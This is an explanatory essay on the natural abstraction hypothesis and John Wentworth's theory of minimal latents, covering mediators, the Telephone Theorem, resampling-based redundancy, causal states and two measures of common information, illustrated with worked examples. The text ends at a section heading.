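# Minimal Latents and Natural Abstractions: How High-Level Variables Can Be Derived from Low-Level World Models

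## Why agents could model one world with different variables

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, a wide range of minds in the same environment, whether people, animals or trained neural networks, come to use approximately the same high-level concepts, such as "tree" or "temperature". John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), set out the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He was interested in it because people care about trees, cars and other people rather than the positions of particles, so a machine needs some way to translate human concepts into its own in order to act on human wishes.

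The theory of minimal latents is an attempt to derive high-level concepts mathematically from a low-level model, which is a probability distribution over many detailed variables such as pixels or particle states. The observables are the variables whose joint distribution an agent models. A latent variable, or latent, is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain the observables. Roughly, a minimal latent is the smallest latent that accounts for all the information the observables contain about each other.

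Two models can make identical predictions using quite different latents, so it isn't obvious that a theory of natural abstractions should work. Yet people mostly understand each other, even though nobody has coordinated the latents they use.

### One distribution, two latents

The first of these facts comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's indeterminacy of translation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, this is the thesis that a sentence always has alternative translations and that nothing objective in the world can decide which is right. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) extends the problem to probabilistic models, which can agree on every testable prediction yet have radically different internal structures. This claim is more modest than Quine's, because it holds only that predictions do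 not determine which latents a model contains and leaves open whether there is a fact of the matter about what a latent means.

Suppose two villages, east and west, each have a wet or a dry day, and Alice and Bob have both learned the correct probabilities. Alice's model has a hidden weather front that is overhead on half of all days. Each village is independently wet with probability 0.9 when the front is overhead and 0.1 when it is not. Bob's model has no front and uses the weather in the east as its latent variable. The east is wet on half of all days, and the west matches it with probability 0.82.

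| East, west | Probability | Alice's calculation | Bob's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| wet, wet | 0.41 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.82 |
| wet, dry | 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.18 |
| dry, wet | 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.18 |
| dry, dry | 0.41 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.82 |

No amount of weather data from the two villages could favour one model over the other. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) gives a similar example in which one model is more complicated. Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a big neural network, yet they would offer the same odds on any bet about the numbers.

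Both latents in the weather example make rain in the east and rain in the west conditionally independent. If Alice knows that a front is overhead, the probability of rain in the west is 0.9 whether or not it rains in the east. If she doesn't know whether there is a front, rain in the east raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.82. In general, two observables X₁ and X₂ are independent given a latent Λ when P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ), and Λ is then called a mediator between them. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives another example, in which two pictures share the same green lines, but two people drew the purple lines separately and at random. The pictures are independent given the green lines. Bob's latent is trivially a mediator, because once the weather in the east is fixed, it can't vary with the weather in the west. Wentworth and Lorell use the general result that X₁ by itself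 always mediates between X₁ and X₂, and so does X₂. Any pair of observables therefore has more than one possible latent.

Entropy can measure how different the front and the weather in the east are. The entropy of a variable, H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), is the uncertainty about it in bits. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X, and it is zero exactly when X determines Y. Someone who knows the weather in the east still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether there is a front, and vice versa, so neither latent is a function of the other.

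Mutual information is how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X). The weather in the west village has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the weather in the east village reduces this to 0.68 bits, so the mutual information between the two is 0.32 bits.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)], measures the average loss, in bits, from using a distribution Q when the true one is P. A forecaster who treated the two villages as independent would give each row of the table a probability of 0.25 and lose 0.32 bits a day. This equals the mutual information because the loss from wrongly assuming that two variables are independent is always the mutual information between them.

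A Bayes net is a diagram of a model in which arrows run from variables to the variables that may depend on them. The net X₁ ← Λ → X₂ stands for the equation P(Λ, X₁, X₂) = P(Λ) P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ), with one factor for each variable, conditional on whatever has an arrow into it. Both the front and Bob's latent satisfy this net when used as Λ. In Wentworth and Lorell's usage, an arrow allows a dependence but does not require one, so a distribution in which all the variables are independent satisfies every net over them. A distribution satisfies the net to within an error ε if its KL divergence from the product on the right-hand side is at most ε. Wentworth and Lorell also use the net Y ← X → Y, in which a variable appears twice. This net requires Y to be independent of itself given X, which is possible only if X determines Y, and its approximation error is H(Y | X). In the weather example,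 that error is 0.47 bits whichever latent is used as Y.

### What a toddler has to know before the word "apple"

If predictions constrain latents so little, people should misunderstand each other far more often than they do. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell describe a word as calling up mental content in the hearer, which has to match what the word calls up in other people. Nobody can inspect this match directly, so a child has to guess what a word means from hearing it and seeing the things around them.

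Very little of that guess can come from the examples. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. If a concept is a rule that classifies every possible image as containing an apple or not, there are 2^(2^8,000,000) possible concepts, because each image can be classified independently. Picking out one of them with no prior information takes 2^8,000,000 bits, one for each image. Toddlers seem to need only one to three named apples. (That figure comes from parents' reports, not an experiment, but the argument would hold even if it were wrong by a factor of a million.) Wentworth and Lorell conclude that nearly all the work of identifying what a word might refer to happens before the child hears the word.

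A named example can provide more than one bit of information, because most scenes a child sees contain no apple. Suppose each candidate concept appears in one scene out of a thousand, independently of the others. When a parent says "apple", the child can then rule out all but about a thousandth of the candidates. Three such scenes leave about one in a billion, which amounts to about 30 bits. To learn the concept from three examples, the child must therefore start with at most about a billion candidates, far fewer than 2^(2^8,000,000).

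Experiments with toddlers fit this picture loosely. In *Lexical Leveraging in Novel Word Learning*, Yuile, Kueser and colleagues start from the finding that toddlers retain new names for objects better in categories they already know more about. Words seem easier to retain when children can connect them to existing structure. But these children already have some vocabulary, so the finding can't show that the structure was there before their first word.

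The second step of the argument matters more for the hypothesis. The child and the parent go on to agree about apples that neither has seen before, so their lists of candidates have to be roughly the same as well as short.

In 2022 one reader objected that the counting credits the wrong source. Take a neural network with a trillion parameters, each stored in 64 bits. It can represent at most 2^64,000,000,000,000 different functions, and that is a vanishing fraction of 2^(2^8,000,000). Whoever chose the network's architecture had therefore supplied all but 64 trillion of the 2^8,000,000 bits before the network saw a single image. The name for what a learner brings to the data in this way is inductive bias. On this accounting it does almost everything, and observation, with or without labels, does almost nothing. (The objector granted that this assumes the network can represent the correct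 concept exactly. The original argument makes the same assumption about the toddler.)

The objection's arithmetic is correct, and it makes the large number much less striking. Any learner of finite size must exclude nearly all conceivable concepts, so the exclusion is no evidence about apples or about the world. But the objection doesn't refute the claim that examples of apples contribute very little, since the argument always allowed for "priors" alongside general observation. It also doesn't explain why parent and child agree. A trillion-parameter network still has 2^64,000,000,000,000 functions open to it, far too many to narrow down to one using three named apples, so something else must rule out most of them, in nearly the same way for parent and child.

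The argument can't identify what leads a parent and child to the same concept of an apple. It might be the world, if apples form a cluster that any competent learner would find, or it might equally be the human brain, which parent and child have in common. Only the first possibility supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, and evidence from human conversation alone cannot distinguish between them.

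Minds built differently from ours would provide stronger evidence. Dogs and neural networks do learn human categories, usually from more examples than a child needs but far fewer than brute force would take. However, a commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that a system trained on pictures with English captions has to learn the distinctions English draws in order to predict the captions. Its agreement with people may therefore come from the captions rather than the pictures.

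In the same discussion, Wentworth also used word learning to argue that he expects the set of natural concepts to be approximately discrete. One person may have the concept of snow and another lack it, but two people will not have different concepts of snow that are arbitrarily close, so a rough indication of a concept is enough to identify it. A commenter doubted this and argued that concepts should shift continuously with small changes in a mind's values, learning methods or training. Wentworth answered with the example of data points in six clumps. Different clustering algorithms will draw slightly different boundaries, but they will find six groups, or three, or two, and not a continuum of groupings. That seems right for clumped data, but the example illustrates discreteness more than it supports it, because a large part of the hypothesis is that the world's data are clumped for most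 of the things people have words for.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits the hypothesis into claims that could be true or false separately.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary with many fewer dimensions than the system has. For example, a gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but predicting what the gearbox will do requires only the gear's angle of rotation. Convergence is the claim that many kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech.

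The weather example shows that the first claim does not imply the second. The front is a good summary, a single bit that explains all the dependence between the villages, yet Bob's model does not use it. Convergence could also hold without human-compatibility, if most minds settled on variables for which people have no words. One commenter in the discussion drew a related distinction between a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that compact summaries work well for prediction, and a stronger "unique abstraction hypothesis", that there is only one natural set of them. The success of science, which Wentworth cites in his favour, is evidence for the useful abstraction hypothesis. The commenter thought that rival schools within a single science counted against the unique abstraction hypothesis.

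Another commenter gave an example that is harder to reconcile with convergence. Sailors trained in traditional Polynesian navigation find their way between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Western anthropologists had great trouble understanding this, and some thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although it may not exist at all. The traditional navigators found it extremely hard to see what a bird's-eye chart was meant to represent. People with the same kind of brain can therefore cross the same sea successfully using different variables. Both groups still shared the concepts of islands and stars, so the case is evidence against the view that all working concepts converge, but not against the view that many do.

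Whether an example of agents using different variables counts against the hypothesis depends on how many concepts the hypothesis is meant to cover, and statements of it vary on this. In the 2021 essay, the summaries are "exactly" the concepts that people typically use. The Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of Wentworth's slides, makes the claim about most human concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critic's essay, opens by summarizing the hypothesis as claiming only that there are some abstractions that a wide variety of systems should converge on. If any example refutes the first version, Polynesian navigation does, but it is compatible with the last.

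Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions, and convergence as closer to mathematics, a matter of proving which learners will find which summaries in which environments. When a reader asked whether convergence could be tested more simply, by checking that many systems give the same predictions and advice, Wentworth said no, because the hypothesis concerns the structures that systems use internally. These can differ completely even when the systems behave identically, which is Quine's problem again. Theorems also have limits. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of Wentworth's work, separates the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from any particular mathematical description of those abstractions. The description could be wrong even if the hypothesis is right, and a proof about ideal reasoners would not establish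 what a trained network does.

The 2021 essay proposes a kind of experiment for each claim. To test abstractability, an experimenter runs a detailed simulation of something realistic and checks whether the information that reaches distant parts of it is low-dimensional. To test human-compatibility, the experimenter checks whether that information picks out objects a person would recognise. To test convergence, the experimenter trains a system in a simulated environment whose abstractions are already known, then looks for those abstractions inside the system. The first two experiments need a practical way to compute which information about a system reaches its distant parts. The direct method, integrating over every noisy variable in between, was intractable for any simulation of interesting size.

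## Information that survives at a distance (2020 to early 2022)

Those integrals come from Wentworth's first definition of a high-level variable. His 2020 essays and his slides for the Topos Institute define it as a summary of whatever information in one chunk of the world is relevant to things far away from it. If X stands for all the details of the chunk, a function f(X) is such a summary when P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y far away from X. Someone who knows only f(X) can then predict distant things as well as someone who knows every detail of the chunk.

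Nothing in this definition makes the summary small. That is the separate claim of abstractability, and Wentworth's slides make it only for well-chosen chunks.

### A box of gas

Suppose a sealed, insulated box holds a litre of air at room temperature, which contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A classical description gives six numbers for each molecule, three for position and three for velocity. "Far away" can mean far away in time, so we can ask which of these numbers would help predict the state of the box an hour from now.

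The positions and velocities of individual molecules become useless for prediction almost immediately. A molecule of air typically travels more than a hundred times its own width between collisions, so a small error in its direction grows roughly a hundredfold at the next collision. Even an error of one part in 10²⁰ makes the direction unpredictable after about ten collisions, and each molecule collides several billion times a second.

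The collisions can't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. A physicist can calculate the temperature, density and pressure from these three numbers instead of the original roughly 10²³. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates pressure, volume, amount of gas and temperature. If someone discovered another quantity that the collisions leave unchanged, it would belong on the list too.

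Chaos alone does not destroy information, though. If the molecules obeyed Newton's laws exactly, one could recover the box's present state from its state in an hour by running the laws backwards. The details would be scrambled, but the mutual information between the two states would not have fallen. For information to be lost, the chaos must magnify some noise, which Wentworth takes from quantum uncertainty in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021).

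### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth named his theorem after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. The mathematical version is a Markov chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, in which each message depends on the earlier ones only through the message just before it.

Physical systems contain such chains because things interact directly only with what is near them. Suppose someone across a kitchen tries to measure a toaster's temperature from the air. The toaster's state is M₀, and successive shells of air around it are M₁, M₂ and so on. The toaster can affect the measurement only through every shell in between. Each shell is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that splits the rest of the model into two sides that are independent given the set. For the box of gas, the blankets are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times.

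Wentworth's slogan was that, in the long run, a chain either conserves information perfectly or loses it completely. *Natural Abstractions* contains a precise statement and a full proof. For any such chain there are functions f₁, f₂, … with two properties:

- P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | fₙ(Mₙ)) for every n, so fₙ(Mₙ) contains everything that Mₙ reveals about M₀.
- The values fₙ(Mₙ) converge in probability as n grows, so distant neighbouring layers have almost the same summary.

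The function fₙ is the forecast of M₀ that a perfect reasoner would make from Mₙ. Two values of Mₙ get the same summary if they lead to the same forecast.

The proof starts from a standard result, the data processing inequality: passing a message on can't add information about its source. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) therefore never rises along the chain. It can't fall below zero either, so if it is finite to begin with, it must level off, and the loss at each step must shrink towards nothing. That loss is

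I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁),

where the right-hand side is the information that Mₙ would still add for someone who already knew Mₙ₊₁. It equals the average KL divergence of the forecast made from Mₙ relative to the forecast made from Mₙ₊₁. When the loss approaches zero, the two forecasts must therefore approach each other.

If a step loses no information, the two forecasts are identical. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* proves this for variables with finitely many values. A step preserves all the information about M₀ if and only if there is a function of each of the two neighbouring messages such that the two functions are equal with probability 1 and contain everything either message reveals about M₀. Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint. In the game of telephone, the length of the message gets through reliably only if each player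 whispers a message of the same length as the one they heard.

Suppose each message has two bits, each initially set by a fair coin flip. Every player copies the first bit perfectly and flips the second with probability 0.01. After n steps, the second bit equals its original value with probability (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2, so the information it carries about that value is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin with that bias.

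| Steps | Chance that the noisy bit is right | Information left in the noisy bit | Information left in the copied bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.919 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.559 bits | 1 bit |
| 100 | 0.566 | 0.013 bits | 1 bit |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits | 1 bit |

Far down the line, the best forecast of the original message depends only on the copied bit. Predictable changes don't destroy information. If every player inverted a bit, a listener who knew their own place in the line could undo the inversions. Similarly, the air some distance from a toaster is systematically cooler than the toaster, and someone with a good thermometer can correct for that difference but not for random air currents.

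### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. If each player flipped the noisy bit with a probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the information would still vanish in the limit, but it would take about a million steps to fall to 0.013 bits. For most purposes that bit is effectively conserved, yet the theorem groups it with the one that is nearly gone after 100 steps. This matters because people use concepts at moderate distances. Information about a gear's rotation speed is relevant to someone a few feet away, but, as *Natural Abstractions* points out, noise would erase it long before it reached another galaxy.

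The theorem also doesn't limit the size of the summary. A chain that copies every detail forever satisfies the theorem, and its summary is all of M₀. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to the 2023 review, quotes Wentworth citing the theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries. The theorem provides no such reason, so abstractability needs other evidence.

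Wentworth's slogan can also mislead, because information can survive without any constraint ever holding exactly. In his example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an original, with an independent random error in each, and throws the original away. They then do the same with each new piece, round after round. If each cut has a typical error of 1 cm, then after 20 rounds there are about a million pieces, each typically wrong by about 4.5 cm. But their average length is wrong by only about 1 cm, and the next round will change it by less than a thousandth of a centimetre. So the average settles down, and however many rounds follow, it still measures the original string with an error of about 1 cm. Yet the averages of two successive rounds are never exactly equal. Wentworth suspected that every constraint that holds only in the limit involves averaging of this kind, but he had no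 proof.

In an "uncharitable summary" of the theorem, a commenter on the essay wrote that to predict M₀ from Mₙ, it is enough to remember your forecast of M₀, and that this forecast eventually stops changing. The commenter thought Wentworth wanted to replace the forecast with something like temperature or volume, but saw no general way to find such a quantity. They also noted that the theorem keeps M₀ fixed and varies the layer used to predict it. A high-level variable is defined the other way around, as a summary of a nearby chunk that can be used to predict many distant things.

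I think the summary is uncharitable but accurate, though it leaves out why Wentworth wanted the theorem. Searching for constraints means solving equations, which is often hard but much easier than integrating over every variable in between. The practical gain came slowly. According to the *Overview*, by the end of 2022 Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade had each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and had basically failed. Wentworth had more success with a "local" version of the calculation in a network that generates images, but he had not written up either experiment.

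### Redundancy and resampling

The summary also depends on how one draws the blankets. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview from May 2022, the host imagined a house with two directional antennas, one transmitting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. The summary would include the cartoon if the blankets were drawn along one beam, the heart rates if they were drawn along the other, and neither in most directions. Some concepts have no obvious location; a reader of Wentworth's work gave the examples "it is nighttime" and "illegal".

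By then Wentworth had already proposed a definition that needs no notion of distance, in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022). It starts from the observation that good abstractions can be learned from many places. Any small patch of a spinning gear reveals how fast the whole gear is turning. Any of a great many pencils would teach someone that pencils are usually made of wood and graphite. To find information that is redundant in this sense, Wentworth asks what would survive if one kept throwing parts of the system away and guessing them back:

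1. Take variables X₁, …, Xₙ with a known joint distribution, and draw a value for each.
2. Pick one variable at random, discard its value, and draw a new one from its distribution given the current values of all the others.
3. Repeat step 2 a great many times.
4. Measure the mutual information between the final values and the starting values.

Whatever information remains is the abstraction. Applied to human genomes, the procedure would redraw each discarded genome to match the others wherever they all agree. If a tenth of the others had some mutation, the new genome would have it with a probability of about a tenth. The process would soon erase information about which person had the mutation, but it would preserve what human genomes have in common.

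Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling and use it to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the influence of the starting point to fade quickly, but Wentworth treats slow fading as a sign that the variables share information.

The smallest example has two variables, a fair coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, resampling either variable from the other restores its value, so the one bit survives forever. If the record is wrong a tenth of the time, each resampling has a 10% chance of introducing an error. After ten resamplings that alternate between the two variables, only about 0.013 bits of information about the starting values remain.

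With more variables, imperfect copies can preserve information for much longer. Suppose a million people each measure the same stick, with independent errors of about 1 mm. Redrawing the stick's length from the measurements shifts it by about a thousandth of a millimetre, and redrawing all the measurements from the new length shifts their average by about the same amount. After 100 rounds the length has drifted by only about 0.014 mm, but after 100 million rounds it has drifted by about 14 mm, and almost no information about the starting length remains.

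The stick reveals a difficulty in the definition. With any finite number of variables, if every combination of values is possible, the process eventually forgets everything. To get an abstraction that lasts forever there must be infinitely many variables, and the result then depends on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds goes to infinity first. Wentworth wrote that he would deal with this mainly by ignoring it and hoping that a mathematician would clean it up. When the 2023 review appeared, nobody had yet given the limit a precise definition. (The later theorems of Wentworth and Lorell tolerate approximation, so they avoid the problem.)

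### Why resampling preserves what travels far

When all interactions are local, the Telephone Theorem connects the two definitions. In a gear, for example, each chunk of metal interacts directly only with its neighbours. We can draw nested layers of metal around one chunk so that no variable belongs to two layers. Information that travels far through these layers must end up in some quantity that each distant layer determines by itself, which in the gear is the rotation speed. Resampling any one variable changes at most one layer, so the other layers still determine the quantity's old value, and the new draw must be consistent with it. The same is true of every later redraw, so resampling preserves all the information that travels far, however we draw the layers.

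This argument treats the constraints as exact, and the reviewers who restated it in 2023 did not turn it into a full proof. It also works in only one direction. For example, a long row of variables could be split into neighbouring pairs, with both members of each pair recording the same private coin flip. Resampling any variable restores it from its partner, so the process preserves every flip, yet no flip reveals anything about the world beyond its own pair. A million pairs would give an "abstraction" of a million bits. The *Overview* describes this kind of case and recommends resampling several variables at once so that only highly redundant information survives, but this requires choosing how many to resample.

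Wentworth also claimed that distant parts of the system are independent given everything that resampling preserves, which is what would make the abstraction useful. Once you know how fast the gear is turning, the rattling of atoms on one side gives you no information about the rattling on the other. This doesn't follow from the argument about layers, because learning an extra fact can create a dependence. For example, two fair coin flips are independent until you learn whether they match. So Wentworth needed another theorem, that variables which interact only with their neighbours still do so after conditioning on the preserved information. He could then apply the Telephone Theorem again to whatever was left.

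He only sketched its proof, aiming for "physics-level rigor", and warned that the sketch probably contained subtle errors. *Natural Abstractions* reports that he later told the reviewers the sketch was incorrect and the theorem itself might be false. This removed the main support for the independence claim. In the essay, he had also declared abstractability "basically proven", while admitting that he had not yet addressed the dimension of the summary. Abstractability is the claim that this dimension is low, so the declaration would have been premature even if every proof had been sound.

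Another commenter asked where the probabilities come from. Redrawing a patch of the gear requires a distribution over what the patch might be like, and if the universe contains no real randomness, that distribution reflects what some observer knows. Different observers might then get different abstractions, which would defeat the purpose. In reply to a different reader, Wentworth said he was using a "God's eye" model of the world and expected agents inside it to be able to measure only its natural abstractions. But that expectation is very close to the convergence claim, so it can't be used to argue for that claim. Minimal latents, his next proposal, also start from a probability distribution.

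### An older approach: causal states

Computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues developed from the late 1980s, also derives high-level variables from low-level dynamics. In this theory, two histories of a system are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Each class of equivalent histories is a causal state. Wentworth's fₙ is nearly the same construction, since it also groups detailed states that lead to the same forecast. The main difference is what the forecast has to cover.

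Suppose a machine prints a string of 0s and 1s. After a 1 it always prints a 0, and after a 0 it prints either digit with equal probability. There are about 9 × 10²⁰ possible histories of 100 digits, but they fall into just two causal states, because only the last digit affects what comes next. The causal state is no use for long-range prediction, though. The difference it makes to the probability of a 0 halves with every digit, and after 20 digits it is about one in a million. In the limit, the summary in the Telephone Theorem would discard the causal state entirely. If the machine instead alternated strictly between 0 and 1, there would still be two causal states, but the current one would determine every later digit, so both theories would keep it.

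Unlike Wentworth's abstractions in early 2022, causal states have an exact definition that doesn't require an infinite chain of layers or endless resampling. But they must preserve everything that helps predict the future, including the very near future. For the box of gas, that would mean tracking every molecular detail that affects the next billionth of a second.

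## Minimal latents and their first reviews (2022 to 2023)

Wentworth's earlier definitions all begin with the environment. In December 2022 he began instead with a mind, modeled in the standard way as a Bayesian agent. He supposed that the agent had observed its environment long enough to learn the distribution of the observables to arbitrary precision. The agent must still choose its latents, and the example of the two villages shows how much freedom the distribution leaves it. Wentworth asked whether there is some latent whose information the agent will have whichever latents it chooses. If there is, two agents could rely on sharing that information without ever having met, which would explain how a parent and child attach a word to the same thing.

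### The mediator that every other mediator contains

Suppose the observables X₁, …, Xₙ are n trees, each described in full detail. Someone who examines a few trees learns facts that help predict the others, such as how branches divide or what bark looks like. Wentworth's first condition is that the latent summarises everything the trees reveal about each other. In other words, it must be a mediator:

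P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

Bayesian methods for clustering data usually make the same assumption, that members of a cluster are independent given the cluster's parameters.

Plenty of useless latents satisfy this condition. One is the complete list of facts about every tree, Λ = (X₁, …, Xₙ). Given that list nothing is left to vary, so the trees are trivially independent, but the agent has gained nothing by using it. The second condition excludes such latents. A mediator Λ* is a minimal latent if, for every other mediator Λ,

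P(Λ*, Λ, X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(Λ*) P(Λ | Λ*) P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

As a Bayes net, this is Λ* → Λ → X, where X stands for all the observables. Someone who already knows Λ would not change any prediction about the trees after learning Λ*, so I(Λ*; X | Λ) = 0. For tidiness, Wentworth added a third condition, that Λ* contains nothing irrelevant to the observables, such as the result of an unrelated coin toss.

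Λ* and Λ in the formula may belong to different agents. Alice's model gives a joint distribution over her latent and the observables, and another agent's model gives one over that agent's latent and the observables, but neither model contains both latents. Wentworth therefore requires that some joint distribution satisfy the formula and agree with both models. If the rival latent is a function of the observables, only one joint distribution agrees with both models, and the arguments below mostly use rivals of that kind.

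### Why the information has to be redundant

With two observables, X₁ is itself a mediator, and so is X₂. A minimal latent can't contain any information about the observables that either of these rivals lacks, so

P(Λ* | X₁, X₂) = P(Λ* | X₁) = P(Λ* | X₂).

Either observable alone therefore reveals as much about the minimal latent as both together. This result depends on the word "every" in the definition. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper explained, about a similar proof there, that if the comparison were with just one rival latent, one could not substitute X₁ and X₂ for that rival.

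Both latents in the weather example fail this test. Bob's latent is the weather in the east, and someone who knows only the weather in the west is still 0.68 bits uncertain about it. Alice's latent is the front, and someone who knows the weather in the east could learn another 0.21 bits about it by looking at the west.

With three or more observables the argument must change, because two trees are not usually independent given a third. But all the trees except one do form a mediator, because only one tree can still vary once the others are fixed. The information in a minimal latent must therefore still be available when any single observable is dropped, a property called weak redundancy. This property connects the definition to resampling, since discarding one observable and redrawing it from the others can't change information that the others fully contain.

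Strong redundancy, the ability to recover the latent from any one observable, does not follow. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin flips and X₃ records whether they match, so any two of the three determine the third. A mediator must determine all three values. If it left two combinations possible, they would differ in exactly two places, and conditional independence would also allow a combination that takes one of those two values from each, which breaks the matching rule. The minimal latent is therefore the whole list (X₁, X₂, X₃), which contains 2 bits. It can be recovered from any two observables, but a single observable reveals only 1 bit of it.

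### When a minimal latent exists

Let F stand for all the information that survives the loss of any single observable. Wentworth's answer to the question of existence was that there is a minimal latent exactly when the observables are independent given F, in which case F is the minimal latent. He only outlined the proof, and described the result as essentially a repackaging of one from his earlier essay *A Correspondence Theorem*. For finitely many observables with finitely many possible values, a full argument is short:

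1. Take any mediator Λ and fix its value. The observables are now independent, so any value that one of them can still take can occur alongside any values that the others can still take.
2. Start from one possible combination and turn it into another by changing one observable at a time. None of these changes can alter F, because the other observables determine it.
3. F therefore has the same value in every combination that is still possible, so Λ determines F. If F is also a mediator, it is the minimal latent.
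4. In the other direction, suppose a minimal latent exists. Like any mediator, it determines F. By weak redundancy, it contains nothing about the observables beyond F. Since the minimal latent makes the observables independent, F must do so too.

For two observables, steps 1 to 3 reduce to one line of information theory. Both X₁ and X₂ determine F, so H(F | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0. This result, that a mediator determines whatever is redundant, later became the first theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's paper. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an alternative proof, also using information theory.

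In the simplest example where a minimal latent exists, A, B₁ and B₂ are independent fair bits, and the observables are X₁ = (A, B₁) and X₂ = (A, B₂). The observables share one bit of information, A. Given A, only B₁ and B₂ can vary, and they are independent, so A is a mediator. Each observable determines A, so every other mediator must determine it too, which makes A the minimal latent. Other mediators include X₁, which has 2 bits, and (A, B₁, B₂), which has 3.

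Adding information to a mediator can stop it from being a mediator, so not every latent that contains A is a rival. For example, suppose a latent consists of A and whether B₁ and B₂ match. Someone who knows this latent and X₁ can work out X₂ exactly, so the observables are not independent given the latent.

Now let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a noisy copy of it, flipped with probability 0.1. Their mutual information is 0.531 bits. Suppose some function f of X₁ always equals some function g of X₂. Since X₁ = 0 can occur with either value of X₂, f(0) must equal both g(0) and g(1). The same is true of f(1), so f and g are constant. X₁ and X₂ therefore have no perfectly redundant information, but they are not independent, so there is no minimal latent.

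The same is true whenever every combination of values is possible. F is then empty, and a minimal latent can exist only if the observables were already independent, in which case it has nothing to explain. This is why the two villages have no minimal latent. *A Correspondence Theorem* had arrived at the same restriction while examining which parts of a current scientific model must have counterparts in any future theory that predicts well enough. Its theorem applies exactly when the model makes deterministic predictions about how some of the observables are related.

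### Two kinds of common information

Information theorists had studied this problem for two variables in the 1970s, and had ended up with two different measures of what the variables have in common. Péter Gács and János Körner defined common information as the largest entropy of any variable that X₁ and X₂ each determine. For two observables, that variable is F. Aaron Wyner instead considered every mediator Λ and took the smallest possible value of I(X₁, X₂; Λ), the information that a mediator contains about the pair. Mutual information always lies between the two:

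Gács–Körner common information ≤ I(X₁; X₂) ≤ Wyner common information.

| | Shared bit | Noisy copy | Two villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gács–Körner common information | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 0.531 bits | 0.320 bits |
| Wyner common information | 1 bit | 0.873 bits | 0.742 bits |
| Does a minimal latent exist? | Yes | No | No |

Because X₁ and X₂ each determine F, their mutual information splits into two parts: I(X₁; X₂) = H(F) + I(X₁; X₂ | F). The second part is zero exactly when F is a mediator. So two observables have a minimal latent exactly when their Gács–Körner common information equals their mutual information, which means that all the information they contain about each other consists of facts that each determines on its own.

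The "smallest" mediator can mean the one with the least information about the observables, which is Wyner's sense, or one that every other mediator contains. In the noisy-copy example, the smallest mediator in Wyner's sense is a hidden fair bit that X₁ and X₂ each copy independently, with an error probability of about 0.053. It contains 0.873 bits about the observables, less than the 1 bit in X₁. But X₁ is also a mediator, and it doesn't contain all of the hidden bit, since someone who knows X₁ can learn another 0.17 bits about the hidden bit from X₂. In the weather example, Alice's front is the smallest mediator in Wyner's sense.

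Wentworth's purposes depend on inclusion. An agent that uses X₁ as its latent has a good model but doesn't have the hidden bit, so others couldn't count on the agent to understand a word for that bit.

A tiny amount of noise can break inclusion. Suppose that in the shared-bit example, X₂ contains a copy of A that is wrong one time in a million. The mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.99998 bits, but the Gács–Körner common information drops to zero and the minimal latent disappears. Real measurements are never perfect copies, so the exact theory hardly applies to them.

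### Weakening the condition for infinite systems

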